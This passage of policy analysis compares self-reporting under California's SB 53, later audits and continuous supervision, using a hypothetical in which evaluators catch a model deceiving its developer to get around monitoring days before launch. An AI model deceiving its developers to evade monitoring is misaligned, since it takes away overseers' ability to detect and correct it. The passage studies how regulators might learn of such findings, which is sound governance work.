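Under self-reporting, California officials might never hear about the deception. SB 53 counts a model's deceiving its developer to get around monitoring as a critical safety incident only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to bring it out. The evaluators found the deception in such a test. If staff had seen it during ordinary internal use and decided that it met the definition, the developer would normally have had 15 days to report it, one day more than remained before launch.

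As Lawfare notes, the public report that the developer owes before the release might not help either. The developer's staff could write it after executives had decided to go ahead, and leave out the deception if they did not consider it catastrophic. An evaluator who objected could go to the Attorney General, who could ask questions and later sue if the company had broken its framework. In the meantime, only the company could postpone the launch.

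Suppose an auditor arrives eight months after the release, when the developer has probably released two more models. If the developer had committed in its framework to holding such a model back, the auditor can report a material deviation, but the report comes too late to affect this launch directly.

The audit could still affect the launch indirectly. An executive who expects an auditor to read the minutes of the release meeting may be less willing to overrule the evaluators, or may just be more careful about how the minutes describe the decision. An auditor who interviewed the evaluators separately would be more likely to find out which had happened.

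Under continuous supervision, a supervisor with access to the test records could see the result the next morning. The supervisor could ask whether the company planned to retrain the model, who would decide whether to release it, and whether the evaluators agreed with that decision. They could also ask other developers to run the same test. If the regulator had legal power to block the model, it could insist on a retest. Otherwise, the supervisor could warn the company's directors and hope that executives did not want a public dispute.

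Supervisors would still depend on what the company recorded. An evaluator might tell a manager about the deception in person and wait until after launch to write it up, or describe it in the records as a "logging anomaly". A supervisor who saw the full result might still say nothing, and executives could later cite that silence as evidence that the release was reasonable. To prevent this, a law could require the supervisor to record an objection, or a reason for not objecting, before the launch.
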